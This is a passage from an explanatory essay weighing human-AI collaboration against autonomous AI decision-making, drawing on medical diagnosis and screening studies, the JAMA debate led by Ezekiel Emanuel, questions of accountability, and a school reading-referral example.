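### Other ways to combine a person and a machine

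A professional can see the AI's answer and then decide, but another option is to pool answers from people and AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that did this with more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI models, because people and machines tended to make different mistakes.

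Pooling opinions can beat a human final say. Suppose two teachers judge each referral without seeing the tool's advice or each other's notes, and the school follows the majority of the three opinions. Each teacher is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When the tool is right, the majority is wrong only if both teachers are wrong, which happens 4% of the time, so *A* is still 0.96. When the tool is wrong, both teachers must be right to outvote it, which happens 64% of the time, so *B* rises from 0.30 to 0.64. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, the school gets 92.8% of its referrals right. Real teachers would share some mistakes with each other and with the tool, so the gain would be smaller, and the school would pay for two teachers' time.

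Another arrangement is to give some cases to the person and others to the AI. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure, but its help did not improve their average accuracy, mainly because they gave its output too little weight. Help was most useful when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and radiologists read the rest, seeing its opinion only when they are unsure. In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI pairs that split a task did better than pairs that did not, though this was a comparison between studies and not an experiment.

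Dividing the work between AI and radiologists worked in a Swedish breast-screening trial of nearly 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software first estimated each woman's risk, then one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest risk, with the AI's marks on the screen. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported that screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers that came to light by the end of the follow-up, against 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

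Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, considers better reading of medical images, confirmed in randomised trials, to be AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far (Topol, 2026, *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*). The Swedish trial is strong evidence that radiologists can do better with AI than without it. But no scan went to the AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. The radiologists also didn't make every important decision, because the software had already decided how many of them would look at each woman's scan.

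### The argument for letting AI decide alone

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist and former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that autonomous AI will probably provide better care than physicians who use AI, at least for the thinking part of medicine.

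Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out the main evidence for the claim that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: drawing information out of patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In 159 simulated consultations, expert reviewers preferred the way AMIE, a Google system, took a patient's history to the way doctors did. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors did, although the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

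Their next premise is that this gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skills. The rapid improvement is hard to dispute, but the evidence that doctors lose skills is mixed, as the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies showed.

The conclusion depends most on Emanuel and his co-authors' premise that once AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, a doctor who corrects it will make the results worse. They rely on the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone. They also point out that people often reject advice from algorithms, and that highly trained experts do so most. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to add an error than to remove one.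 The arithmetic above supports this. A doctor who corrected 30% of such an AI's mistakes would improve the results only if they spoiled fewer than about three in 10,000 of its right answers.

They conclude from these premises that AI alone will be ready for some medical work, "maybe many" workflows, by 2030. They exclude surgery and other physical procedures. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they also make an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

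Two of the four authors have money at stake. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online care company, and his son Neal runs Curai. This is a reason to check their choice of studies, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, notes that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend, and thinks it entirely possible that doctors will make AI's decisions worse.

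The premise about hybrids is not enough to support the essay's conclusion. The reviews mostly measured one arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer and can change it. They don't show that every arrangement does worse, and some did better, as with the pooled diagnoses and the bird photographs. The reviews' findings also differ. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, called the evidence preliminary and found that doctors using language models did not always beat the models alone, which leaves open that they sometimes did. In the Madrid consultations, Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference between doctors with the tool and the tool alone, but the estimate was uncertain enough that either could be much better.

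### Do the results hold for real patients?

According to Southwick, Topol objected that the studies did not come from real medical practice. In a written case, a doctor has already chosen and checked the facts and left out most of the noise. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that AI will often beat doctors when it starts from curated facts, and that doctors who intervene may get in the way, but he doubts that patients could supply those facts themselves. In an Oxford study he cited, laypeople who described a case to a chatbot got worse diagnoses than the same AI produced from the written case.

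In an exchange published in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that the laypeople were passing on someone else's symptoms, so "the worst headache of my life" could become "a bad headache" on the way. They also cited a study of 461 real online visits in which an AI questioned the patients and made better recommendations than the doctors, who could see the AI's recommendations. Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department. Using the first notes, it reached the right or a very close diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two senior doctors, according to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*

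The objection that AI can only solve tidy cases is already weaker than it was, but the emergency department model still read notes that nurses and doctors had written. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that a doctor also examines the patient, hears hesitation in a voice and phones other people. He sees the model as a second pair of eyes that could warn doctors when they are going wrong. Wachter now thinks AI will eventually learn to make sense of messy cases, so he would not rely on this limitation to secure doctors' future either.

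### Do better answers make patients healthier?

Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, objects that a better diagnosis on paper doesn't necessarily make the patient healthier. Hospitals have measured for decades whether staff follow recommended steps, and have found that doing better on these measures doesn't always improve care. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

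That trial tested an AI that helped clinicians, so it is at least as much evidence against the hybrid that Ranji's colleagues want to keep as against AI alone. His general point applies to both. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance and seldom measured patient outcomes. Emanuel agrees that AI needs testing in real clinics, and says such tests are scarce because rules on approval, liability and payment are lacking.

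### Who answers for the mistake?

Around the time the essay appeared, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for how doctors work with AI. It keeps doctors at the centre of care but doesn't insist on preserving every task they do now. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, responded to the essay by saying that running a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026), Jolene Ackerson recalls acting on a feeling that something was wrong with intensive care patients whose scans and scores showed no change, and being right each time. Her instinct may well have been good, but to know whether it beat the data, one would also need to count the times when something felt wrong and nothing was. Ackerson also says that someone has to answer for the result when an algorithm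 gives a confident but wrong answer.

That is a good reason to name someone, but naming a doctor can be unfair to her. Medical Protection, which defends clinicians in legal claims, warns that a British doctor who rejects good AI advice may face a negligence claim, and one who follows bad advice may become the "liability sink" for a system she doesn't control (Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*). Green's worry that front-line staff take the blame for a flawed tool applies here too. A hospital or manufacturer could answer for an AI that works alone, as a bus company answers for its brakes. It might also have more power to fix the AI than any doctor.

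*Beyond the Exam* takes a firmer line, proposing that some decisions stay under human authority however well AI performs, because passing an exam can't show whether a system can answer for what it does. Who makes those decisions would then not depend on who is more accurate. Patients would sometimes get a worse decision so that a person could make it, and someone would have to explain to them why that was worth it.

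Wachter's last defence of doctors is that they do more than diagnose and prescribe. He compares them to doormen, whom people expected to disappear once doors opened automatically. As TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* explains, doormen also take in parcels and listen to complaints, and expensive buildings still employ them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping doormen doesn't kill anyone, but letting doctors overrule better advice might. Both sides could be right, since a doctor could stay to explain a grim prognosis without having the power to change the dose.

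### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

All of this arithmetic assumes that someone can tell afterwards which decision was right. Chess programs stopped needing human partners in a game with fixed rules for winning. The reading referral has no such rules, so even a perfect prediction could leave the question open. Suppose a tool correctly predicts that the free place would raise the boy's score by four points, or the score of a girl in his class by the same amount. The boy would miss science, his favourite lesson, and the girl is further behind. The prediction can't settle whether the place should go to the child who is furthest behind, or how much a term of science is worth.

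This reason would still hold however much the AI improved. It is a stronger reason for people to choose the goal than for the teacher to decide each case, because the school could adopt a rule ("the place goes to the lowest scorer") and let software apply it. The rule would be quick and consistent, but it would ignore the science lessons. If the school wants those lessons to count, somebody has to weigh them for this boy, and his parents have as good a claim to do that as his teacher.

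A second reason is that the teacher knows things that are not in the data. This is Meehl's broken-leg argument, which concerns accuracy, so it weakens as the AI becomes better informed. The flu stops being a reason once the school connects the tool to its attendance records. The teacher discovered that every note about halting reading came from sessions in front of the class, but a good model could also detect that pattern and suggest that someone hear the pupil read alone.

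The teacher would still know some things that the tool does not. The boy may have told her that another child laughs when he reads aloud, and he may not want that in a file. A school has good reasons not to record everything a child confides. So she will probably keep some advantage over the tool, but a smaller one each year, and she has to distinguish the facts that justify overruling it from those that only seem to. She can test her judgement by writing down the fact that made her overrule the tool each time and checking in the summer how often those facts mattered.

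The parents also deserve an explanation from someone who is accountable for the decision. If the father says that his son's hearing has been poor since the winter, that person must be able to consider this, change the decision and take responsibility if it was wrong. The teacher could pass on a more accurate AI's reasons, which might be better than her own, but the parents would still need such a person. Even a tool that is right 99 times in 100 gets one child wrong, and his parents must be able to find someone with the power to do something about it.

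Instead of having the teacher decide first, the school could let the tool make the referral and give a named member of staff the time and authority to reverse it. This is close to what the law already requires for some automated decisions. But like any appeal, it would help only the parents who come forward, whereas a teacher who decides first looks at every case.

### Teaching tasks that depend on one another

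Han (2026), in *Why teaching resists automation in an AI-inundated era*, gives a reason specific to teaching. Han argues that tasks such as planning, explaining, marking and giving feedback can't be separated and handed over to AI as cleanly as people who expect it to take over teaching tend to think, because each task supplies information that the others need. Marking shows a teacher what to explain again, feedback affects the next plan, and a pupil's trust in the teacher affects how he takes a correction. A comment that fits the rubric may be wrong for a child who has just lost confidence.

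Engineers can divide very complicated machines into parts for different teams to build because they can specify in advance how the parts fit together. Han claims that nobody can do this for teaching, because how its parts fit together depends on a child's interest, anxiety and sense of belonging, which teachers see only in part and which change during the lesson. AI can still find materials, draft worksheets and write routine letters, but Han would keep teachers in control of judging pupils' reasoning and deciding when to step in.

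Part of Han's evidence will date quickly. In some of the studies, language models undervalued good answers that went beyond the text and rewarded tidy but shallow ones, and newer models may do better. The claim that human unpredictability limits automation is also weaker than it looks, because unpredictable pupils limit teachers as well. Sarbin's students had moods and worries too, and predictions of their marks based on two numbers were as accurate as the counsellors' predictions. Han gives no experiment comparing a school that has divided up the work with one that has not.

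The argument about shared information holds up best in the referral case. The teacher had to decide by Friday, so on Wednesday she listened to the boy read alone and learned that he stumbles in front of an audience. She can use that on Monday when she chooses who reads aloud, and later when she writes his report. If the tool had made the referral, even correctly, she would have had no reason to listen to him, and he would have kept stumbling in front of the class.

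A more accurate AI wouldn't change this, because she would still lose her own knowledge of the boy, however good the referral was. A system that ran his lessons, marking and referral together could carry information between them without her, so the argument is strongest against handing over one task while she keeps the rest. The argument also doesn't show that she must have the final say. The school could let the tool decide and still ask her to hear each child read alone once a term. At ten minutes each, a class of thirty would take five hours, which the school would have to take from something else.
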